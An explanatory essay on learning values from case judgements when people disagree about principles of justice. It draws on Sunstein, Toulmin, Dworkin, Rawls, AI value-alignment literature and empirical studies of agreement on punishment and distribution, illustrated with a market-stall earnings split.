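# Learning values from judgements about particular cases when people disagree about principles of justice

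## Cases, verdicts, principles and what it means to learn from them

Value learning is the attempt to infer from people's judgements or choices a standard that a system can apply to situations nobody has judged yet. The idea arose in artificial intelligence research because people find it very hard to write down what they care about as instructions. Justice is an awkward subject for value learning because philosophers have disputed what justice requires since Plato. Yet people with different views will often agree that a particular wage is unfair or that a particular division is fair. If a system could learn from those agreements, nobody would have to settle the philosophical dispute first. A small quarrel about money shows why this approach is attractive and where it may go wrong.

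Mina and Paul run a stall at a Saturday market and take 300 pounds. Mina worked eight hours and Paul four. Mina supports herself and a daughter, while Paul supports only himself. They cannot agree on a split, so they ask two friends. Ruth says Mina should get 200 and Paul 100, because Mina did two thirds of the work. Omar proposes the same split, because two of the three people who live on the money are in Mina's household. Each thinks the other's reason is bad. Ruth thinks the size of Mina's family is Mina's own business, and Omar thinks paying by the hour rewards whoever happens to be free on Saturdays. Mina and Paul do not mind, because the friends agree on how to split the money.

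### The vocabulary

A *case* is a described situation, real or invented, that someone has to judge, such as the stall on that Saturday. A *verdict* is the judgement someone gives on one case. It can be numerical, like the split of 200 and 100, or a word like "just" or "unjust". A judge here is anyone who gives a verdict. A *ground* is the consideration that a judge thinks makes the verdict right. Ruth's ground is hours worked, and Omar's is people supported.

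A *principle* is a general statement that links features of cases to verdicts. Ruth's might be "divide earnings in proportion to hours worked", which gives Mina 300 × 8/12 = 200. Omar's might be "divide earnings in proportion to the number of people each partner supports", which gives her 300 × 2/3 = 200. The two principles give the same division here, but they would rarely do so at other stalls.

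A ground commits a judge to less than a principle does. Ruth can point to the hours without believing that hours decide every division, and moral particularists, who hold that right and wrong do not depend on general principles, would see nothing wrong with this. She may also not have a ground ready. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) writes that "People can know that X is true without entirely knowing why X is true", and gives the example of someone who knows that slavery is wrong and that every person should have just one vote, but not exactly why. When a judge does offer a ground in support of a verdict, it may not be what led the judge to that verdict.

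Suppose Ruth also applied her thought about the stall to wages, taxes and inheritance, and held in each case that people should get what their effort has earned. She would then have a *conception of justice*, a particular account of what justice requires, as opposed to the concept of justice that rival accounts share. Omar could build a rival conception based on need.

### Fitting a standard to judged cases

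The *value learning* reference page on LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing about AI risk appeared, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011). *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gave an early account of how it might work with examples. Soares observes that it is close to impossible to write a rule by hand that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from labelled pictures. A system might learn values the same way, with people rating some outcomes and the system working out how to rate the others.

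To apply this procedure to justice, someone would collect a few thousand cases, each with a human verdict, and set some aside for testing. The rest, the training set, go to a *learner*, typically a program with a great many adjustable settings. The learner produces a verdict on each case, compares it with the human one, and adjusts its settings slightly to come closer next time. After enough rounds, it reproduces most of the human verdicts. The collector then tests it on the cases set aside, which were not used in training. Its score is the share of these on which its verdict matches the human one. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this splitting of data into training and test sets as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

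Some cases are held back because a program could get every case in the training set right just by storing them. It would have Mina's 200 pounds on file but no answer for the following Saturday. To *generalise* is to give the right verdict on cases outside the training set, and *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) treats this ability as what separates learning from recall. The textbook adds that no learner can generalise without making assumptions about the process that generated the data, which mathematicians have formalised as the "no free lunch" theorem. Together, these assumptions are called the learner's inductive bias. A learner biased towards rules about hours and one biased towards rules about households would both fit the first Saturday exactly, so their verdicts on the next Saturday would depend partly on their biases.

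On a test of this kind, a verdict counts as right if it matches the human judges' verdict, and the judges may be wrong. Sunstein points out that in reasoning by analogy, even if everybody agrees that two cases are alike, it does not follow that either was rightly decided. Similarly, a learner with a perfect score has reproduced its judges' verdicts, including any mistakes.

A high score can mislead even as a measure of imitation. Soares retells an old machine learning parable in which programmers train a system to tell photographs of woods hiding a tank from photographs of empty woods. It does very well on the photographs held back for the test and badly on new ones. The empty woods had been photographed on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, and the system had learned to measure brightness. The same thing could easily happen in the market example. Suppose that in a thousand judged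 stalls, the partners' hours are always in the same ratio as their household sizes. A learner that divides by hours and a learner that divides by household size will both score perfectly on the held-back cases, because those cases come from the same thousand. The two learners will give different answers at the first stall where one partner works longer hours and the other has the larger family.

### What the records contain

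The simplest useful record of a judgement contains the case, the verdict and the judge. The example below uses Ruth and Omar on two Saturdays, with the hours reversed on the second.

| Case | Verdict (Mina / Paul) | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| First Saturday: Mina works 8 hours, Paul 4; Mina supports two people, Paul one | 200 / 100 | Ruth |
| First Saturday, as above | 200 / 100 | Omar |
| Second Saturday: Mina works 4 hours, Paul 8; households unchanged | 100 / 200 | Ruth |
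| Second Saturday, as above | 200 / 100 | Omar |

The first two rows differ only in the name, so a learner trained only on those rows could reasonably treat Ruth and Omar as interchangeable. The last two rows show that they disagree. Without the column for the judge, those rows would give contradictory verdicts on the same case, and a learner built to give a single answer might well average them. It would then give Mina 150 pounds, which neither friend thinks is fair.

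Collections of judgements vary a good deal in how much they record. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and strangers tell them whether they were in the wrong. Its dataset contains 22,451 disputes from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 comments on them, each with a verdict and a written reason. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) describes a collection in several languages in which judges choose an action and then rate, from 1 to 5, how far each of four ethical frameworks (duty, utility, rights and virtue) bore on the choice. The judges also fill in questionnaires about their moral and cultural outlook.

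Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, recorded judges' reasons separately from their verdicts. They took 500 short items, 100 of them about justice, from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions, and gave each item to three human judges from a pool of five. On a justice item, each judge first said whether somebody's expectation was reasonable and then picked one reason from a short list: deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial, or some other reason. In one item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for having sold him a nice truck. All three judges found this reasonable and ticked "deserved". Several of the language models given the same items, including the three most capable, found it unreasonable.

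A list like that is a real improvement on verdicts alone, but it is coarse. Ruth and Omar could both tick "deserved" for Mina, Ruth because of effort and Omar because of need, and the record would show them in complete agreement.

### Three kinds of disagreement

People can disagree about the *verdict*. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen opens *The Idea of Justice* with an example, recounted in The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real*. Three children want one flute. Anne is a trained musician and can make the best use of it, Bob is the poorest and has no other toys, and Clara worked for a long time to make it. According to Eureka Street, a utilitarian would favour Anne, an egalitarian Bob, and a libertarian Clara. Disagreement over verdicts is the easiest kind to find because it is visible in the recorded verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* gives every dispute a consensus level,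 from 0.5 where the commenters split evenly to 1.0 where they all agree.

People can also agree on the verdict but disagree about its *ground*, as Ruth and Omar do. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One of his examples is protecting endangered species, which some people support because they believe we have a duty to nature and others because an obscure species may one day yield a medicine. A consensus level computed from verdicts doesn't measure disagreement about grounds, so a dispute can score 1.0 even when the commenters' reasons contradict each other.

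This also happens outside moral judgement. Researchers who study how people label text use the term "within-label variation" for cases where judges choose the same label but explain it differently, and *LiTEx* (2025) classifies this variation. The judges' usual task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that judges who reasoned alike on such a task were very likely to choose the same label, but those who chose the same label often reasoned differently. This finding doesn't automatically apply to judgements about dividing money, but it suggests that giving the same answer is generally weak evidence that people reasoned the same way.

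In a study closer to justice, by Machidon and colleagues, five human judges agreed with one another on about 88% of final verdicts across all the moral domains. When they explained why an everyday action was wrong by choosing one or more of ten moral principles, their choices overlapped by only 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Some of that gap comes from the format, because judges who can pick several principles have more ways to differ than judges who answer yes or no. On the justice items, where judges picked a single reason, they matched 73% of the time. Part of the remaining mismatch must be disagreement over verdicts, since the choice between "deserved" and "not deserved" largely follows the verdict.

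Another of their items shows why the reason for a verdict matters when the case changes. Somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every human judge and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three humans labelled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labelled it morally wrong. If the driver instead said that he had just washed the car, irrelevance would still be a reason to reject the excuse, but moral wrongness would not.

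Finally, people can share a principle and disagree about its *application*. Ruth and Hana may both believe in dividing by hours worked, but Hana counts the two hours Paul spent driving to the wholesaler on Friday and Ruth does not. Sunstein gives weightier examples. People who all condemn murder disagree about abortion, and people who all favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Dataset designers sometimes remove this kind of disagreement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses scenarios that each present two actions and a moral rule, and keeps only those where the human judges agreed that exactly one action broke the rule. That is sensible for an experiment about something else, but it excludes the cases where people disagree about what a rule means.

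Other researchers assume that the problem is small. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, have each judge compare pairs of behaviours several times over, once overall and once for each named value. Their method scores a behaviour separately on every value and gives each group of like-minded judges its own weights, so that a group's overall score is the weighted sum

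*w*₁ × (score on value 1) + … + *w*ₘ × (score on value *m*).

The weights differ between groups, but the scores are the same for everyone, because the method assumes a near-consensus on what each value means. They cite medicine as a field that has one. They can check the assumption against the data with a quantity they call coherence, which is one minus the average share of pairs that a judge ranks differently from the common scoring on a given value. The scheme fits Ruth and Omar well enough, since they weigh work and need differently, but it doesn't fit Ruth and Hana. They disagree about what "work" covers, and the common scoring can match only one of their views.

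People can also agree on a mid-level principle without sharing a theory behind it or agreeing on how it applies to particular cases. Sunstein describes people who accept that government may not discriminate by race but have no shared theory of equality and dispute whether the principle permits affirmative action.

### Three questions about learning from agreement

*Do people in fact agree on cases?* Learning from cases requires verdicts that people share. The stall example is no evidence that such verdicts exist, because its numbers were chosen to fit. Figures such as the 88% above are limited evidence, because they come from five people of broadly Central European background judging items that the researchers had selected. Any such figure depends on who the judges were and how the cases were selected.

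*Do agreed cases settle new ones?* Ruth and Omar agreed about the first Saturday, but their agreement did not settle the second. The same problem arises when inferring goals from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many different reward functions, which represent an agent's goals numerically, can explain the same behaviour. A learner could guess, or it could recognise that the judged cases do not settle the new one and hand it back to people. Taylor et al. (2016) list the second option first among their research topics, asking how to train systems to notice and report such cases.

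*Is the way the cases are extended acceptable to people who hold different principles?* A learner could extend the first Saturday's verdicts smoothly and score well on every test by considering hours alone. Omar would then have a complaint, even though he endorsed every verdict in the training set. Sunstein argues that when judges in court avoid grand theories, the losing side's theory may still prevail on another day: "They lose a decision, but not the world". A system that turns agreed verdicts into one general rule can remove that possibility. Omar agreed to 200 pounds for Mina, and his agreement would have helped produce a rule that cuts her share in half the week she has to stay at home with her daughter.

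## Agreeing on the verdict while disagreeing on the reason

Appeal court judges are regularly in the position of Ruth and Omar. Several of them have to give one ruling, they may hold quite different views of liberty or equality, and the parties cannot wait for them to settle those differences. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, explains that the judges agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation of why, and leave deeper questions alone. If an abstract idea divides them, they look for a more particular one that they can share.

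John Stuart Mill had an earlier version of this idea, and Sunstein quotes him at the start of his 1994 lectures on the subject. Mill was a utilitarian, but he thought happiness too complex to pursue except through secondary ends, and he observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about those ends. He explained this by saying that mankind are "more nearly of one nature, than of one opinion about their own nature". Mill was writing about agreement on intermediate principles, while Sunstein extends the idea to rulings on single cases.

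### How judges decide without a theory

Judges who avoid theory still give reasons, which Sunstein calls low-level principles. A low-level principle is compatible with several large theories, such as utilitarianism, and does not derive from any one of them. Suppose the law already forbids an employer to fire a worker for doing jury duty, and in a new case an employer has fired a worker for refusing to commit perjury. The judge notes what the two cases have in common and looks for a principle that explains the earlier ruling, perhaps that an employer cannot require a worker to commit a crime. That principle also covers the new case, so the worker wins. A judge who believes in free labour markets and one who believes in strong unions could both sign that opinion.

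Most of the difficulty lies in finding the principle. Any two cases differ in some way, and someone has to decide which differences matter, so Sunstein denies that analogy ever goes directly from one particular case to another. Avoiding abstract theory doesn't guarantee agreement either. An American statute set a thirty-year minimum sentence for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale, and a man named Smith had traded a gun for cocaine. The Supreme Court's majority held that bartering a gun to people engaged in crime is as dangerous as carrying one. Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that Smith was unlike the people Congress wanted to punish, because he had not threatened to shoot anyone. Both sides argued by analogy, without offering a theory of punishment, and reached opposite verdicts.

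Sunstein's account of the United States Sentencing Commission comes closer to value learning, because the commission in effect took its standard from a record of verdicts. The commission's seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences based on deterrence, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. So the commissioners based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences and gave specific reasons where they departed from it. Sunstein warns that ignorance, confusion or prejudice may have shaped those past sentences.

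Sunstein claims seven advantages for agreeing on a verdict without agreeing on the reason. Several concern peace and civility, since judges who do not need to attack each other's deepest convictions can go on working together. Others help judges get the law right. A theory of free speech based only on autonomy, or only on democracy, will conflict with firm judgements about particular cases, because people value speech for more than one reason. Case-by-case rulings can reflect these different reasons. They also leave room for change, as when courts that had condemned racial discrimination went on to ask whether sex discrimination was relevantly similar. Following precedent also saves judges time. Nicholas Caputo has since applied Sunstein's account to AI.

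Much of this argument depends on the special position of courts. Judges are short of time, lack an electoral mandate, and must treat earlier decisions as fixed even when they dislike them. In ordinary moral argument, anyone may take back an earlier judgement, and Sunstein accepts that analogies may settle less there. A better test of the argument would be a group that has to answer hard moral questions without binding precedent.

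### The commission that agreed

The United States Congress created such a group in the 1970s, after a dispute about research on fetuses. This National Commission was to recommend rules for publicly funded experiments on human beings. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the Commission for several years, describes it in *Equity and Principles* (Toulmin, 1982). Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. They had to say under what conditions members of vulnerable groups, such as young children and prisoners, could take part in research.

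Toulmin reports that the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on details such as the consent procedures for medical research on five-year-olds. Many onlookers had expected a shouting match, but the commissioners never split into scientists against the rest. He says the agreement lasted as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it closely with clearer and easier ones. They knew what they had agreed on, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it". When they asked themselves which principles justified their conclusions, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones.

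Toulmin thought that the commissioners were surer of their recommendations than of the principles they cited for them. If he was right, their confidence in the recommendations can hardly have come from the principles. He came to think that people appeal to principles to connect a moral judgement with their other beliefs about God, nature or politics. The public quarrel over abortion seemed to him to confirm the danger of starting from principles. People who weighed the claims at different stages of pregnancy could still discuss the matter, but those who set an unqualified right to life against an unqualified right to choose reached deadlock.

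Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, turned this experience into a general account of moral reasoning. Their book *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) defends casuistry, the old practice of resolving moral questions by comparing cases. A casuist starts with a paradigm case, whose verdict hardly anybody disputes, and then changes the circumstances to consider cases that are less and less like it.

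A man who has borrowed his neighbour's axe should return it when the neighbour asks. If the neighbour is drunk, the man should probably keep it until morning. If the neighbour is sober but has threatened to kill his brother, the man should refuse. If the neighbour has only muttered that his brother deserves a fright, people will start to disagree. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues from a similar case, returning weapons to a friend who has gone mad, that justice can't be defined as giving back what one owes. A casuist would keep "give back what you borrow" as a maxim that holds firmly in cases close to the paradigm and less firmly in cases further from it.

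A learner could also use degrees of distance to report less confidence the further a new case is from the ones people have judged. But it would need a way to measure that distance. The second Saturday at the market stall has the same household sizes as the first but quite different hours, so Omar would call the two cases close and Ruth would not.

### What the commissioners had in common

Toulmin's story leaves out that the commissioners agreed on some principles as well as on verdicts. Their *Belmont Report*, which the government published in 1979, sets out three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice in distributing the burdens and benefits of research. Congress had told the Commission to identify basic principles, so the report does not show whether the members had reasoned from these principles or drew them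 out of cases they had already decided. Either way, a Catholic and a humanist could both accept respect for persons and give different reasons why persons deserve it.

That is roughly what Sunstein's account predicts, and it counts against the boldest version of Toulmin's. Commissioners who compared a five-year-old with an adult volunteer had to agree that the ability to understand the experiment was a relevant difference. Without some shared sense of relevance, the comparison with easier cases could not have persuaded anybody. But the three principles alone cannot have produced the commissioners' verdicts. The *Belmont Report* uses the example of prisoners to show that respect for persons can support conflicting conclusions. The principle seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer and protecting them from the pressures of prison life that may lead them to do so.

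Toulmin's own lecture gives another reason for caution. He recounts that for Rome's first three centuries its judges, the pontiffs, decided disputes without citing rules or giving reasons. This worked because early Rome was a small community with a common tradition about fairness and property. Rules multiplied as the city grew, took on junior judges whom people trusted less, and acquired foreign subjects with their own customs. If that history is right, agreement without stated principles draws on a shared background, and eleven American professionals may have had much in common despite their different religions. Surveys would be needed to find out how far such agreement extends beyond one committee.

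Members of official commissions also have a motive to agree. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, cites the chairman of a later body, the President's Commission on medical ethics, who argued jointly with a colleague that a commission without coercive powers can persuade only if its members are nearly unanimous. When that commission discussed access to health care, its staff wanted to speak of a right to care but most of its members did not, and they settled on a "societal obligation" to provide access. One critic complained that this deprived badly served patients of the language in which they could make demands. Nobody has shown that the National Commission's members compromised in this way, and Toulmin's account of them freely offering rival reasons suggests that they did not have to give those reasons up.

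Moving to particular cases sometimes fails too. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them. The committee could not agree about pregnant patients. Some members thought a pregnant Witness had the same right as any other to refuse a transfusion that would save her life. Some physicians saw the fetus as a second patient and could not accept her refusal. After two years and several changes of mind, the committee wrote down the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and clinician. Although the class of cases was already narrow, the members could not settle it without saying what a fetus is, and they disagreed about that.

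### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges could never be sure of avoiding such questions. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he imagines a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and works out the theory that best justifies the whole of the law. Dworkin thought ordinary judges do a small part of the same job. To say that one case is like another, a judge must rely on a principle. If somebody objects that the principle fits badly with other decisions or is morally wrong, the judge can answer only by appealing to something more general, which can be challenged in turn. Dworkin later called this process "justificatory ascent". He accepted that judges seldom need to take it very far, but he thought they could not know in advance when a case would require it.

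Sunstein concedes much of this. He accepts that without a fair amount of theory, judges cannot decide some cases at all and cannot decide others well. He asks them to adopt "a presumption rather than a taboo" against using theory. He welcomes a theory that judges can agree on and have good reason to believe, and suggests that American antitrust law may have found one when it came to rest largely on economic efficiency.

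He denies that an ordinary judge is Hercules with less time. Many people wrote the precedents over many decades to address different problems, so no single theory is likely to fit them all. Hercules would have to discard many decided cases to make the rest consistent. An ordinary judge has to follow cases she believes were mistakes, because people have relied on them and because litigants in similar positions should get similar treatment. She also owes some restraint to colleagues and citizens whose convictions differ from hers.

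This is a good answer for courts, but it is weaker outside the law, where nobody has a duty to preserve a mistaken verdict. Moral reasoners can instead aim at reflective equilibrium, in which principles and case judgements have been adjusted until they fit each other. Dworkin's point also becomes pressing when a learner has to do something new. No low-level principle will give both Ruth and Omar what they think is fair on the second Saturday, and a program that prints a figure anyway favours effort or need without a reason.

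### Consensus, compromise and truce

John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement in which people with different religions and philosophies all endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Sunstein points out that Rawls hopes for agreement on abstractions among people who disagree about particulars, whereas he himself hopes for the reverse. Benjamin also applies Rawls's term to the National Commission, because its members reached the same conclusions from different premises. This wider usage is harmless in a discussion of committees, but it hides a difference that matters to a learner. Rawls's citizens could give it principles but would dispute how to apply them, while Toulmin's commissioners could give it applications but would dispute the reasons behind them.

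A compromise can look like agreement on the verdict from outside. Benjamin's example is the British committee under Mary Warnock that considered research on human embryos in the 1980s. Some people regarded an embryo as the moral equal of an adult, and others gave more weight to what research might do for infertility and congenital defects. The committee's majority recommended allowing research until fourteen days after fertilisation and forbidding it after that. Members of both camps who supported this limit still personally disagreed with it. A recorded compromise can therefore resemble the average of Ruth's and Omar's verdicts on the second Saturday, an answer that neither side thinks is right.

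In a truce, the parties do not even see the terms as fair. Rawls called this a *modus vivendi*. His example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, which Catholics and Protestants accepted only while neither side could dominate the other. One way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask whether each party would keep the terms if they had the power to change them. Ruth and Omar would both keep the 200 pounds, while the parties to a truce would change their terms. A record that contains only outcomes does not show whether the parties would keep them.

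### Two current positions on AI

Some AI researchers doubt that social agreement amounts to much more than workable arrangements of this sort. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. They treat disagreement as permanent, including disagreement about fairness, which people variously understand as equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. They think societies are held together by conventions and institutions such as courts, traffic laws and property rights, and that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting instead of looking for a single set of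 human values.

Their position explains why an argument like Ruth and Omar's might never end, and does not require it to end. It also makes verdicts harder to interpret. Leibo and colleagues note that people may comply with a rule because they think the procedure legitimate, because the state forces them to, because it benefits them, or out of habit, so a society can function even if its members only behave as if they agree. A system trained on that behaviour would learn what people tolerate, which may be quite different from what they think is just. They also doubt that people can tell by introspection which of their moral judgements other cultures would share. Toulmin had attributed the commissioners' agreement to a "natural reason" common to all reflective human beings. If Leibo and colleagues are right, the commissioners could not have known that their agreement came from such a source.

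The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling want more than coexistence between people who disagree. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they criticise the familiar proposals that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many settings, and rest on the wrong kind of justification. In a 2025 Oxford talk on the paper, Gabriel described the proper target as a set of principles that come out of suitable processes and meet a standard of public justification. This develops his argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true ones.

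On this view, Mina is entitled to a reason when a system cuts her share, and the fact that the cut fits what her friends said last week is a poor one. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a similar complaint about current methods, according to MINT's summary of *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourced judgements, training on human feedback and written constitutions for AI provide neither sufficient grounds for believing a controversial answer nor the political legitimacy to act on it.

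Publicly justified principles would still have to be applied to particular cases. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial portion of the data where people label their preferences between AI responses. Ruth and Hana both believe in dividing by hours worked, but they face the same difficulty with Paul's drive to the wholesaler.

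## How much people agree about cases of justice

Researchers have looked hardest for agreement on cases in criminal punishment, where many legal scholars were sure there was none. The criminologist Michael Tonry wrote in 2005 that people's intuitions about individual cases "vary widely". David Dolinko, a law professor, had earlier challenged anyone to rank a list of crimes that included attempted burglary, insider trading, bribing a mine-safety inspector and burning a cross on a black family's lawn. Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, tested this view by asking laypeople to rank crimes.

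### Ranking crimes

Each participant received 24 cards, each describing a short scenario, and ranked them by how much punishment the offender deserved. The scenarios ranged from somebody taking food away from an all-you-can-eat buffet against the rules, through a shop clerk short-changing a customer and a thief stealing a clock radio from a car, to murder and torture. According to Robinson's *Criminal Law's Core Principles*, some scenarios also involved self-defence, provocation, duress, mistake or mental illness, so participants could not just rank the names of crimes.

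The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose *m* people rank *n* cases, and someone adds up the ranks that each case receives. If everybody gives the same ranking, these totals lie as far apart as they can. If people rank at random, the totals come out much the same. *W* compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

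*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each case's total and the average total. If three people all rank theft first, assault second and murder third, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, *S* is 18, and *W* is 1. If one of them swaps theft and assault, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, *S* falls to 14, and *W* to 0.78.

For the 24 scenarios, *W* was 0.95, and participants agreed on 96% of the judgements about which of two offenders deserved more. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compares this with results from other tasks. People judging the brightness of groups of spots also reach about 0.95. Travel magazine readers who ranked eight destinations by attractiveness reached 0.52, and economists who ranked twenty leading journals in their field reached 0.095. The comparison somewhat overstates how much more people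 agree about crimes, because *W* depends on how different the items are as well as on how alike the judges are, and twenty leading journals are probably much closer in quality than a buffet cheat and a torturer are in guilt.

The participants were also unrepresentative of Americans, since 91% were white and 94% had at least a four-year degree. An online follow-up again found very high agreement. Evidence from other countries is older and coarser. In a study published in 1976, Graeme Newman surveyed 2,360 people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, who rated serious offences on a 12-point scale. He reported "general agreement in ranks across all countries".

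Robinson and Kurzban also looked for the limits of agreement. Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, describes a second task in which participants ranked twelve contested crimes in widely different orders. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, list drunk driving, drug offences, date rape, prostitution and abortion among the subjects of disagreement. About 42% of participants would have imposed no liability for bestiality, 23% none for prostitution and 22% none for marijuana use, although all three were crimes at the time. Robinson (2013), in *Disagreements about Justice*, explains that people's judgements of such cases depend on facts that vary with culture and on their own values and experience.

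Even for theft and violence, people agreed on the order of the cases but not on the sentences. Jones and colleagues treat these as separate questions. A society first decides how to punish its worst offender, who might be executed in one country and imprisoned for fifteen years in another, and then fits everyone else in below. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, argues that the second step leaves little freedom, because people distinguish so many cases within a limited range of punishments that each case ends up with a particular sentence. But a ranking doesn't determine how far apart the punishments should be. Two judges can put theft, assault and murder in the same order and both give life for murder, while one gives six months for the assault and the other gives ten years. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, ran seven studies to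 test Robinson's wider theory of punishment and found relatively strong consensus on ranking crimes but less on the punishments themselves. A learner trained only on rankings could work out that Mina should get more than Paul on the first Saturday, but not that she should get 200 pounds.

### The dispute over the core

Robinson and Kurzban called the area of high agreement the "core" of wrongdoing, in which they included physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in exchanges. In *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2009), Braman, Kahan and Hoffman replied that research shows deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Their opening example was a man who can reach his best friend's wedding only by stealing a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger. Americans tended to think about the passenger's property, and Indians about what friends owe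 each other.

Robinson and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people agree about every theft. People who agree about a stolen clock radio may disagree if the thief instead takes the ashes of the car owner's father, because they value the ashes differently. They said the bus ticket example tests views on how much a wedding matters, since everybody in it accepts that stealing is wrong and needs a justification. They also said they had based the 24 scenarios only on general principles that they already knew almost everyone accepts, such as that harming a person is worse than damaging property, and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly, which is worse than causing it carelessly.

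In a rejoinder, *A Core of Agreement* (2010), Braman and colleagues argued that if the researchers left out every feature that people dispute, the agreement they found cannot predict what happens in real disputes, which are often about whether an act belongs to the core. Americans disagree about whether a woman who kills her abusive husband in his sleep is a murderer, and about whether friends who share digital copies of songs are stealing. Values can also affect what people think happened. Braman and colleagues cite the psychologist Mark Alicke, who found that people's norms affect their judgements of whether someone caused a harm or acted voluntarily. Two judges with the same principle about intentional killing may therefore disagree about whether a killing was intentional.

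Robinson and colleagues challenged their critics to change the facts of the contested cases so that people agreed about them as much as they did about the core cases, and predicted that nobody could. Braman and colleagues dismissed the challenge as irrelevant to their point, which it largely was, but meeting it would have seriously undermined the idea of a core. There is good evidence that the core exists, but little evidence about how much of ordinary moral life it covers. The kinds of offence in the scenarios account for 94.9% of offences committed in the United States, but an ordinary assault may well involve a disputed provocation that the researchers would have left out. A learner trained on the 24 scenarios would probably score very well on similar ones, but that would be no reason to trust its judgement in a contested case such as the battered wife's.

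The way the scenarios were written also matters to the idea that people can agree on cases without agreeing on principles. Robinson and colleagues say that agreement on the general principles "does translate into high agreement on individual cases". This is nearly the opposite of Toulmin's account of the National Commission, whose members were surer of their recommendations than of the principles behind them. It is easier to reconcile with Sunstein's view, because a rule that deliberate harm is worse than careless harm is a low-level principle in his sense, which a utilitarian and a believer in retribution could both accept.

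Theorists have persistently attacked the common judgement that a failed attempt deserves less punishment than the completed crime. Suppose a gunman misses a man only because the man bends down at that moment to tie his shoe. The gunman is guilty of attempted murder instead of murder, and many people think he deserves less punishment, although he had no control over the difference. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft code for American states, gives most attempts the same grade as the completed crime, but most states have refused to follow it. According to Robinson and colleagues, the belief that resulting harm matters is strong across demographic groups and cultures, and criminal law professors persuade only a minority of their students to give it up. So a shared judgement about a case can be very stable even when the best-known argument is against it. This judgement still fits a general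 pattern, and Robinson counts "greater harm deserves greater punishment" among the core principles of criminal law.

### Dividing fruit and money

Luck divides people much more when they have to share something out. There is an old candidate for a principle that everybody accepts here. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, quotes the sociologist George Homans, who held that a division between two people is just when their rewards stand in the same ratio as the people themselves:

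*P*₁ / *P*₂ = *R*₁ / *R*₂.

Somebody has to decide what *P* measures before Homans's rule can be applied. Ruth would choose hours and Omar would choose the number of people supported, so they both follow the rule even on the second Saturday, when they disagree.

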